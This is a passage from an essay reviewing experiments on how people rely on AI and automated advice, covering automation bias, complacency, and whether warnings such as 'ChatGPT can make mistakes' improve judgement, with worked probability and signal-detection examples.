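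Suppose a notice above the questions reads "This system is wrong one time in five". Someone who knows they are wrong three times in ten then has a reason to follow the system, but they would have a reason not to if the notice read "two times in five". A general warning leaves the person to estimate the system's accuracy from experience or guess. Following a system after a warning is therefore not in itself a mistake. It becomes one, in the sense that concerns evidence, when the warning or something else the person knows implies that their own answer is more likely to be right.

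Averages can hide such cases. A person who is right 70% of the time overall will be surer of some answers than others. On questions where they are right 90% of the time, the system that is right 80% of the time is correct in only 31% of their disagreements. Where they are right 55% of the time, little better than guessing, it is correct in 77%. The system's accuracy varies too. The imaginary mushroom app gets half of the poisonous lookalikes wrong, so a forager who is right about 70% of them should trust their own eyes over the app.

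The costs of the two possible mistakes may also differ. Say a child has swallowed a tablet, the parent thinks it is dangerous and the system calls it harmless. If dangerous and harmless tablets are equally common, and the parent and the system are as accurate as before on both kinds, the tablet is harmless with a probability of 63%. No sensible parent would wait and see with a 37% chance of poisoning. They would ring a doctor, an option that a comparison of keeping and switching leaves out. (Whether such checking is worth its cost in ordinary cases is a separate matter.)

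Even a person who rightly keeps their answer when a system disagrees should lose some confidence in it. With the system that is right 60% of the time, a disagreement lowers the chance that the person is right from 70% to 61%. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment in which 440 people received computer recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. The switch rate does not capture this loss of confidence. How much of the loss was warranted depends on how good the advice was.

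### Experiments that show only wrong advice

Showing people only wrong advice is an efficient way to study errors, but it makes it hard to tell sensible reliance from careless reliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether participants had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Participants with access to the AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident.

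Someone who always follows a usually reliable system would get every one of these questions wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that following AI is a bad policy in general, and the researchers could not measure how often participants would have rejected right advice. But there are also signs of carelessness. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without the AI. If participants had relied on the AI because they had carefully judged that it knew better, rewarding accuracy should not have reduced their reliance.

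An experiment with both right and wrong advice is easier to interpret. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a chatbot's influence on financial choices. According to the University of Bayreuth's press release, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), 3,700 participants considered fictional savings plans. The chatbot raised the share of optimal choices by over 20 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by almost 30 when it was wrong. If these figures are rounded to 20 and 30, the gains and losses balance when the chatbot is right 60% of the time (20 × 0.6 = 30 × 0.4). People who respond like this do better overall with a chatbot that is right more often than that, even though its errors hurt them badly. Dolan reports that Shaw and Nave also found that people's accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

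Researchers can also build the standard of evidence into the task. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, participants made diagnoses using some private information and advice from human team members and AI agents. The researchers could calculate how probable a diagnosis was given all this evidence, and they analysed cases where the probability was 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 or 0.89. The last three values result when one, two or three independent sources agree and each is right two times in three. At 0.5 the evidence is evenly balanced, so following the AI is not an error, even if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

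### A test case: following AI against one's own information

In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) gave participants advice on decisions with money at stake. Merely knowing that an AI had generated the advice led participants to follow it even when it contradicted both the contextual information available to them and their own assessment. Klingbeil and colleagues call this behaviour overreliance, and it often led to worse results for the participants and for third parties.

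Following an AI against one's own judgement is not necessarily overreliance, since a system that is right 80% of the time may be more accurate than the person using it. Following it against two sources of evidence is harder to justify. If the contextual information and the participant's own judgement were each right 70% of the time and independent of each other, the AI would have to be right more than 84% of the time to outweigh both. But people usually base their judgement on the information in front of them, so the two count roughly as one source and the required accuracy falls back towards 70%.

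The losses are stronger evidence of overreliance. They show that relying on the advice made outcomes worse and, if participants could have foreseen the losses from the information they had, that they relied on the advice more than their evidence justified. The effect of the label also suggests overreliance, because knowing that an AI generated the advice justifies giving it extra weight only for people who have some other reason to think that AI is good at the task.

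Even so, a provenance label is not a warning, so the experiment does not show people disregarding one. It is also unclear whether participants failed to check, because someone who ignored the available contradicting information would have made the same choice as someone who weighed it and decided that the AI probably knew better.

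## Automation complacency, automation bias and other explanations

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tried to distinguish careless reliance on machines from considered reliance, mostly in simulator experiments with pilots and students. Their explanations for why people accept a machine's errors predict different behaviour beforehand, so researchers can often tell the explanations apart by recording more than the final decision.

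### One refusal and its possible causes

A council clerk decides which children get a free bus pass, which is for those who live more than three miles from school. A program works out the distance and recommends "grant" or "refuse". According to a notice on the screen, the program gets one address in twenty wrong, mostly on new housing estates, and clerks should check addresses on those estates on a map that opens with one click. The program recommends refusing a pass to a child on a new estate who lives 3.4 miles from school, and the clerk confirms the refusal.

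Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its known failure rate warrants. A complacent clerk opens the map for only a few of the new-estate addresses instead of all of them. The definition depends only on the monitoring, so a clerk can be complacent for months before the program makes a mistake.

Automation bias means using a system's output as a substitute for one's own search for evidence, so that its errors become one's own. It leads to two kinds of error. The refusal is an error of commission, because the clerk followed a wrong instruction. If the program should have flagged an expired pass but did not, and the clerk therefore did nothing, that would be an error of omission. ("Cognitive surrender", a newer term for adopting an AI's answer with little thought of one's own, covers some of the same ground.)

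Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that a person is biased only if they had access to evidence against the output. A clerk without a map would be misinformed but not biased. They call the bias weak if the clerk has a map but never opens it, which they think resembles complacency and suggests negligence. They call it strong if the clerk reads "3.4 miles" on the map and refuses the pass anyway, which they see as deference to the machine.

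Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg and colleagues, is a preference for advice from an algorithm over the same advice from a person. It would explain the refusal if the clerk would have questioned the same recommendation from a colleague.

Inflated expectation is the belief that AI will help, regardless of what one has been told about the particular system. A clerk with this belief assumes the warning is a formality. Because the belief is about results, it differs from fondness for a system, such as the attachment some people formed to the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

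| Explanation | What a researcher would record | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | How often the clerk opens the map in weeks when the program makes no errors | Fewer checks than the error rate calls for |
| Weak automation bias | Decisions on the same addresses with and without the program, and use of the map | More errors with the program, and the map unopened |
| Strong automation bias | What the clerk remembers of the map just after deciding | The clerk remembers "3.4 miles" |
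| Algorithm appreciation | Decisions when the same recommendation carries a colleague's name | The clerk follows the program more often than the colleague |
| Inflated expectation | The clerk's forecast of their own accuracy with and without the program, just after reading the notice | A better forecast with the program |

Several of these can be true of the same clerk. High expectations might be the reason the clerk stopped opening the map, for example.

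### Monitoring while doing something else

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

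After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. Some of the constant routines were poor, so steadiness seems to matter, not only a good record. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or changing. Participants could therefore spot the failures, but did so less when they also had to fly.

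The researchers measured whether people detected failures, which is not quite the same as whether they looked at the gauges. A person can look at a gauge without taking it in and so miss the failure.

A similar decline over time appears with a more recent kind of AI. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction displayed above the text. One prediction in every block of five was wrong. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted rate of agreement with the wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the tenth. Among those who saw no explanations of the predictions, time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. The order was random, so harder questions at the end cannot explain the rise.

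Complacency could explain this, since people spent less and less time on the biography, which was the evidence against a wrong prediction. But they may also have come to trust the model, which was right 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving other participants five biographies at a time, in sessions at least an hour apart. This did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions overall, and the many sessions annoyed participants, so the comparison did not show which explanation was right.

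### Aided and unaided monitoring

People who miss something while using an automated aid might have missed it without the aid too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999, and Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

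Half of the participants also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Unlike the notices in chat windows, this warning identified a fully reliable source to check against, though it gave no error rate. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

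The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, and the unaided students missed 0.18. Both groups had the same gauges and joystick, so inattention alone does not explain the omissions. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy at these events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six makes it 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

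Most of the aided students had taken in the warning. All 40 later recalled that the gauges and the map were accurate, and 37 recalled that the aid was not. On average, they thought the aid was correct about 82% of the time, below its true rate of 94%, yet they still followed most of its errors with a perfectly accurate instrument on the same screen. This comes close to meeting all four conditions for uncritical reliance, but the experiment did not record whether students looked at the gauge before pressing the button.

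Excessive trust alone does not easily explain it either. Still, students' beliefs about the aid made some difference. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer, judging by the direction of the correlations, although Skitka's report later states the opposite.

The aid still helped overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, the aided students responded correctly to 83.03 and the unaided students to 71.85. The aided students therefore gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed, for a total of 88.67 against 83.68. They would have done better still if they had looked at the gauges each time.

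### Not looking, not seeing and not believing

Skitka's students may have failed to look at the gauges, or they may have looked and preferred the aid. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario that gave them both readings. The student is a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The student must shut down one engine. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

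A score of +1 meant always following the computer, and −1 meant always following the gauges. The average was 0.01. Students usually chose whichever source was more reliable and had no clear preference when the two were equal. In a version about a car with an oil warning, given to 69 students, the average was −0.01. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from failing to check the gauges rather than from discounting what they showed.

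That is a reasonable inference, but a weak one. Choosing on paper takes little effort, and there is no other task to do at the same time. The average also hid differences between people, since in the aircraft scenario many students leaned somewhat towards the computer and many others towards the gauges. The result is better evidence about warnings, because people used exact reliability figures sensibly when they could see the figures for both sources as they chose.

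In the first experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Three groups had an aid that diagnosed faults, and a fourth worked without one. The software hid each reading until the student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

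Eighteen students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, but the other eleven had opened every reading that contradicted it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 92.9% of the students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as one would expect if they had noticed a contradiction. The eleven who followed the wrong diagnosis did not slow down, which suggests that these were not cases of strong automation bias. Manzey and colleagues think many of them kept checking, as their training required, but had stopped paying attention to what they opened. The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

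In a second experiment, the researchers asked 88 students about the readings immediately after the decision. They concluded that commission errors can arise from incomplete checking, inattentive checking, or knowingly setting aside the contrary evidence.

This complicates the fourth condition for uncritical reliance, that the user skipped the checks the warning called for, because a click log would show that the eleven students had done them all.

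### Experts, training and instructions

Most participants in these experiments were students, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices when they reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They regard complacency and bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

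Jovchevski and colleagues describe two examples with professionals. In a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

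A review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace. The finding that complacency disappeared when people had nothing else to do therefore doesn't extend to every kind of automation bias.

The conclusion about training needs a qualification, because training can reduce errors without preventing them. Skitka ran another simulator experiment with 144 students in crews of one or two. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. The rest were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and were also told to verify the instructions. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

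Crews who had learned only that they could verify followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, but this difference was not statistically clear. Those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than crews told only that they could verify. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member made no detectable difference, and none of these measures reduced omissions. Teaching crews how people go wrong therefore reduced one kind of error, while telling them to verify did not clearly reduce either kind.

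Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation, by contrast, was weaker among people with expertise in forecasting. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Algorithm appreciation is a poor general explanation for why people follow wrong outputs. Musso and Kappes found no difference between AI and human advice among the investors they studied, and Skitka's experiments had no human advisor for comparison. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or override it even when it outperforms human judgement. Any claim that people generally follow machines uncritically has to explain this aversion too.

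### Expecting help from an AI described as harmful

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, warned people about an AI that did not exist. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and analysed data from 64. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to indicate which of two letters it was. Each participant did 200 trials with the AI supposedly active and 200 with it supposedly inactive. The researchers said that the active AI measured stress through electrodes on the fingers and adapted the difficulty of the task, but the timing actually varied at random throughout.

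Before starting, 33 of the 64 read that the system was untested, "unreliable" and "risky", and that it had lowered earlier users' performance and raised their stress. The other 31 read that it was reliable and had improved performance and reduced stress.

Participants expected the AI to help whichever description they had read. Averaged over both groups, and over estimates made before and after the task, they estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They also rated on a seven-point scale whether they would do better with the AI. The coefficients that Kloft and colleagues report imply that, before the task, the warned group averaged 0.63 points above neutral and the other group 0.77. After the task, the warned group was almost exactly neutral and the other group was still 0.71 above. Neither the description nor its interaction with time had a statistically clear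 effect, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. But the groups were too small to rule out that the warning made some difference.

Participants did slightly better with the AI supposedly active, answering 7 milliseconds faster on average and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues call this a placebo effect. In earlier experiments with 369 and 100 participants, reported in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them. Expectations rose there too, but error rates did not change significantly.

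Kloft and colleagues then repeated, online, the part about expectations. They recruited 95 people, analysed data from 90 and gave all of them the negative description. Of these, 46 could continue only after correctly answering questions about what they had read, while the other 44 answered the questions without having to get them right.

| Expectation with the AI, after a negative description | Neutral value | No need to pass the check | Had to pass the check |
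|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (1 to 7) | 4 | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (0 to 100) | 50 | 70.05 | 60.70 |
| Extra correct answers out of 200 | 0 | about 20 | about 3 |

Making people understand the warning removed about half of their optimism about speed and overall performance, and nearly all of the gain they expected in correct answers. The remaining expected gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the apparent resistance to the warning was therefore a failure to understand it. The participants' written reasons may partly explain why some optimism remained. Participants described AI as an assistant that would make the task easier in 64 of 180 statements, expressed general trust in AI in 27, and expected it to get in the way in only 13.

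Some of this optimism may have been reasonable. A system that adapts a task to a person's stress sounds helpful, and participants may have given that description more weight than the bad reviews. The experiments had no group that was given a neutral description, so they cannot show how much the warning lowered expectations. They also cannot show whether the optimism was specific to AI, because no group expected help from another kind of machine. In the laboratory, only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed an AI was adapting the task.

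The supposed AI gave participants no answers to follow, reject or check, so the experiments do not show people accepting bad advice. The only poor information was the warning, since no AI existed to worsen anybody's performance, and the participants who expected to do slightly better with the AI were right. People can also expect a system to help and still catch its mistakes. Skitka's aided students would have been correct to expect a better score with the aid, and they could still have looked at the gauges.

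High expectations might make people check less. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure expectations as Kloft and colleagues did, then give the same people a mix of right and wrong outputs and record what they looked at.

### What the clerk's manager could do

The manager who discovers that the bus pass was wrongly refused will probably want to add a stronger warning. Whether that would help depends on why the clerk confirmed the refusal.

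If the clerk was complacent, the most direct remedy is to remove competing work, such as answering the telephone while processing applications. The manager could also plant a few known errors among the program's recommendations. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than a run of successes. They also describe earlier studies in which participants who had experienced a failure in training were less inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them properly.

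The remedy for weak automation bias is to show the map distance next to the recommendation, with the error rates of both, so that users see the distance without having to decide to look for it. Skitka's students chose sensibly between the computer and the gauges under the same conditions.

An order to open the map would not help with a clerk who already opens it without taking it in. The manager could instead require the clerk to read the distance off the map and enter it before the program's recommendation appears. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend tools of this general kind, which they describe as adding "epistemic friction", to make people think before they accept an output.

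If the clerk saw "3.4 miles" and deferred to the program, the clerk may have assumed that the program used better data than the map. Telling the clerk that the map is more accurate on new estates would correct that assumption, but more attention would not. For algorithm appreciation, the manager could similarly show the clerk how often the program and experienced colleagues had each been right about such addresses. If the program is better, the clerk should still prefer it to colleagues, though not to the map.

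If the clerk expects too much of the program, the manager could ask a few questions about the notice before granting access. Kloft and colleagues' online experiment suggests that this would lower the clerk's expectations, but its participants didn't have to make decisions with an AI's help, so it doesn't show how many wrong refusals the questions would prevent.

The clerk may also have had twenty seconds for each application. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. If the workload caused the clerk's errors, the remedy is to hire another clerk.

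## What warnings change in experiments

Several experiments vary only the warning. Their results differ a good deal, partly because the warnings were worded differently and partly because the researchers measured different things.

### The ChatGPT notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning that regular ChatGPT users see every day. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three patient descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the screen showed feedback under ChatGPT's name explaining why the other was correct. Students in the warning group also saw the warning, displayed prominently. All the students could then change their answer.

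Students who got the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. The title states the conclusion a little too strongly for a trial of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have cut the rate of changes to about 8% or raised it to about 32%.

The students also relied little on ChatGPT to begin with, which left the warning little to reduce. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 found in an earlier meta-analysis of judge-advisor experiments. They kept their own diagnosis about five times in six, so they were not following ChatGPT uncritically. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that another caution could not lower their trust much. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it on people who trusted ChatGPT more.

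The warning may have made some students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students gave reasons for disagreeing with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Every case was designed to include signs of both diagnoses, so neither keeping nor changing an answer was clearly a mistake. The trial therefore can't show whether the warning improved anyone's judgement.

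### Lower reliance without better judgement

Signal detection theory describes how people separate signals from noise. Applied to AI answers, it assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the user. Right answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some right ones. The user accepts every answer that seems sound enough to pass a threshold.

The outcome depends on where the user sets this threshold and on discrimination, which is how far apart the impressions of right and wrong answers lie. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, discrimination is

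$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% converts to 0, and 80% converts to 0.84. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero.

Suppose a user reads 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The user's d′, the z-score for accepting right answers minus the z-score for accepting wrong ones, is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. After a notice that AI can make mistakes, the user becomes choosier and accepts only 80% of the right answers. The notice doesn't identify the wrong answers, so this example assumes that d′ stays at 0.80. The z-score for wrong answers is then 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04, which means the user accepts about 52% of them.

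| | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | about 10 |

The user accepts about six fewer wrong answers but also rejects 12 more good ones. A researcher who showed this user only wrong answers would report that the warning cut acceptance from 80% to 52%, and might conclude that it made the user more discerning.

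The value of this trade-off depends on the stakes and on how often the system is wrong. In this example, it is worthwhile if accepting an error does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a good answer. With a system that errs in 5% of its answers, the same change would lead the user to reject one or two more errors per 100 answers, but also about 14 more good answers. Some experiments make half of the advice wrong, so a general warning can look more useful in them than it would be with a good current system.

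A user who rejects a correct answer but then looks it up and finds that it was right loses only some time. Looking answers up can also raise d′, because the user then has evidence beyond an impression. A general warning can therefore improve discrimination, but only through what the user does after reading it.

Researchers rarely report results in these terms. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, only one did, and it varied how polite a chatbot was, not whether users received a warning. Still, anyone can calculate d′ from an experiment that separately reports how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

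### Disclaimers attached to advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson reported both rates in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Their 400 American participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the US law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer, with a small bonus for accuracy. Whether the advice was good or bad was random.

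The first group saw plain advice. The second saw advice with a disclaimer that said "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and explained that the chatbot might not know the full context. The third saw red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that did not give the answer, so they had to work it out.

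The table covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, "right" advice means advice closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate, and "followed" means the participant moved more than halfway towards it. The d′ values come from applying the formula above to the published rates.

| Task and type of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
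|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reasoning, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Reasoning, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Reasoning, answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |
| Jars, plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |

In the jar task, participants who saw the disclaimer behaved much like the imaginary user. They followed less of both the right and the wrong advice, although these decreases may be due to chance, and they were no better at telling the two apart. But on the reasoning questions, the disclaimer made people follow less wrong advice and, if anything, more right advice.

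Bo and colleagues summarise such results by dividing the rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. On the reasoning questions, this ratio rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04), and no other intervention produced a statistically clear rise on either task. The ratio can mislead because it tends to rise when people simply become choosier. For the imaginary user, it rises from 1.19 to 1.54 with no change in discrimination. Greater choosiness does not explain the disclaimer's effect on the reasoning questions, since people did not follow right advice less often. But the result comes from only two questions, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Participants' final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

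The disclaimer helped with the argument task but not the bean-counting task, perhaps because people can check an argument by rereading it but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. However, participants who saw the disclaimer spent nearly the same relative amount of time on the advice as those who didn't, so there is little sign that they checked more.

The disclaimer also affected confidence. On the reasoning questions, participants who had seen it gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice, a difference that no other group showed clearly.

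An experiment in a real course gave a similar but weaker result. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 test of a GPT-4 tutor with 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university. The students used the tutor in an assignment that earned bonus marks. They first answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor's replies included reminders such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

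The tutor often explained this question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising, while their confidence rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the reminders still lost 0.05 marks, and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). The paper's conclusion that disclaimers improved students' performance is firmer than this evidence supports.

Students who were given reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, 26 words on average instead of 22. They may have been adding their own reasoning or questioning the tutor's. Because the tutor was unhelpful on this question, the experiment cannot show whether the reminders would also have put students off good explanations.

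### One general warning, two results

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a task that most people can do well alone. Participants imagined they were clinicians testing for an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient was ill. After a practice round, participants classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation above each one. The AI misclassified ten of them, all with the same 60-to-40 split of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

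In the second of three experiments, 198 people read that AI systems can help to reduce human error. About half of them also read that such systems are "not infallible" and can be biased and wrong. When the AI was wrong, unwarned participants misclassified about 30% of the samples and warned participants 17%. The third experiment compared the same two messages with 165 new people, and the error rates were much closer, at 35% without the warning and 32% with it. In the two experiments combined, the rates were about 32% without the warning and 24% with it, so the warning may have a modest benefit that varies a lot between groups of participants.

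The third experiment also included 78 people who worked without the AI and misclassified only 4% of the same samples. Warned participants made about eight times as many errors, even though everything they needed to catch the AI's mistakes was on the screen. This comes close to the uncritical reliance that the general claim describes, but warned participants still classified about two thirds of these samples correctly. Vicente and Matute did not record whether the people who made errors had stopped looking at the cells or had looked and deferred to the AI.

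The AI's advice was right on the mirror-image samples, where the colours were split 40 to 60, and it reduced errors there. Unaided participants misclassified 13% of these samples, warned participants 5% and unwarned participants 3%. In the second experiment, the warned and unwarned groups each misclassified about 6%. The warning therefore did not make people reject much good advice. This is unsurprising in such an easy task, because people who ignore the advice can usually see the right answer themselves, whereas someone asking about an unfamiliar illness cannot.

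Participants continued to show the AI's bias when they classified samples without its help. In the third experiment, the error rates on the affected samples at that stage were 24% for unwarned participants, 15% for warned ones and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from acquiring the bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unaided one. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, which did not differ significantly. The second experiment supports the conclusion better, with error rates of about 14% for warned participants and 28% for unwarned ones.

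### Stating the error rate

Vicente and Matute's first experiment used specific warnings. They told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about accuracy. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded up.) On the samples where the AI was wrong, the students made these errors:

| What students read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
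|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Only one difference between groups was statistically clear. Students who had read "20% wrong" did better than those who had read nothing, but only in the second half of the samples with AI advice. The "80% correct" group did not differ clearly from either of the others. The experiment therefore gives some support to stating an error rate, but does not establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". Vicente and Matute cite conflicting earlier research on this wording, which mattered in a 2005 experiment but not in more recent work by Kim and Song.

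The warning may have worked by keeping students watchful from the start. Knowing the error rate does not seem to have protected them. At the end, students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than the other groups' estimates of 27% and 35%, yet they had followed its errors most often. Their errors also increased during the session, while those of the students who had read "20% wrong" stayed fairly steady.

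In another experiment, participants did learn something new from the stated rate. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 Americans read transcripts of a 1950s television game show. In each episode, three contestants claim to be the same person, and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five episodes. They then saw an AI's guess for each and could submit it instead of their own, with a possible $3 bonus for a correct final answer. Depending on the group, the AI was right about one, two or three of the five episodes. Roughly half the participants learned how accurate their AI was before deciding.

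| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy stated | Final answers right, accuracy hidden | Final answers right, accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When participants did not know the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whether it was good or bad. On average, they expected it to be right in about three episodes out of five. Learning that it was right in only one or two made them switch less, while learning that it was right in three made no clear difference, presumably because they already expected that. This suggests that a warning reduces reliance when people learn from it that the AI is worse than they expected. That would also explain why the ChatGPT notice had so little effect on medical students who already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight.

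The evidence that disclosure made people more accurate is weaker than the evidence that it reduced switching. With the 20% AI, uninformed participants' final answers were five percentage points less accurate than their first guesses, while informed participants' accuracy did not change. Bhattacharya and colleagues present this as a loss that disclosure prevented. However, the two groups' final accuracy was almost the same, because the informed group happened to have made worse first guesses.

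Informed participants with the 20% AI still switched to its answer in 14% of episodes, which usually lowered their chance of being right. When an AI is right 20% of the time, the correct answer is one of the other two contestants 80% of the time. Even someone who had guessed at random would have a 40% chance of being right when the AI disagreed, twice the AI's chance. But participants knew that one of the AI's five guesses was correct, and some may have switched once in the hope of picking it out, which would be overconfident but not uncritical.

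In other experiments, people followed advice from systems they knew had flaws. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave people an algorithm's advice on an ethical dilemma, and people followed it even after learning reasons to distrust the algorithm. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether images showed enemies or civilians, with advice from a robot that they knew could be wrong. The robot disagreed with participants at random, yet they reversed their judgement in most of those cases. Both tasks left people unsure of their own answers, because an ethical dilemma may have no agreed answer and Holbrook's images were hard to judge. Participants therefore had more reason to defer than somebody counting coloured cells.

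### Doubt in the answer itself

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of expressing doubt in an AI's answer itself instead of in a notice beside it. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

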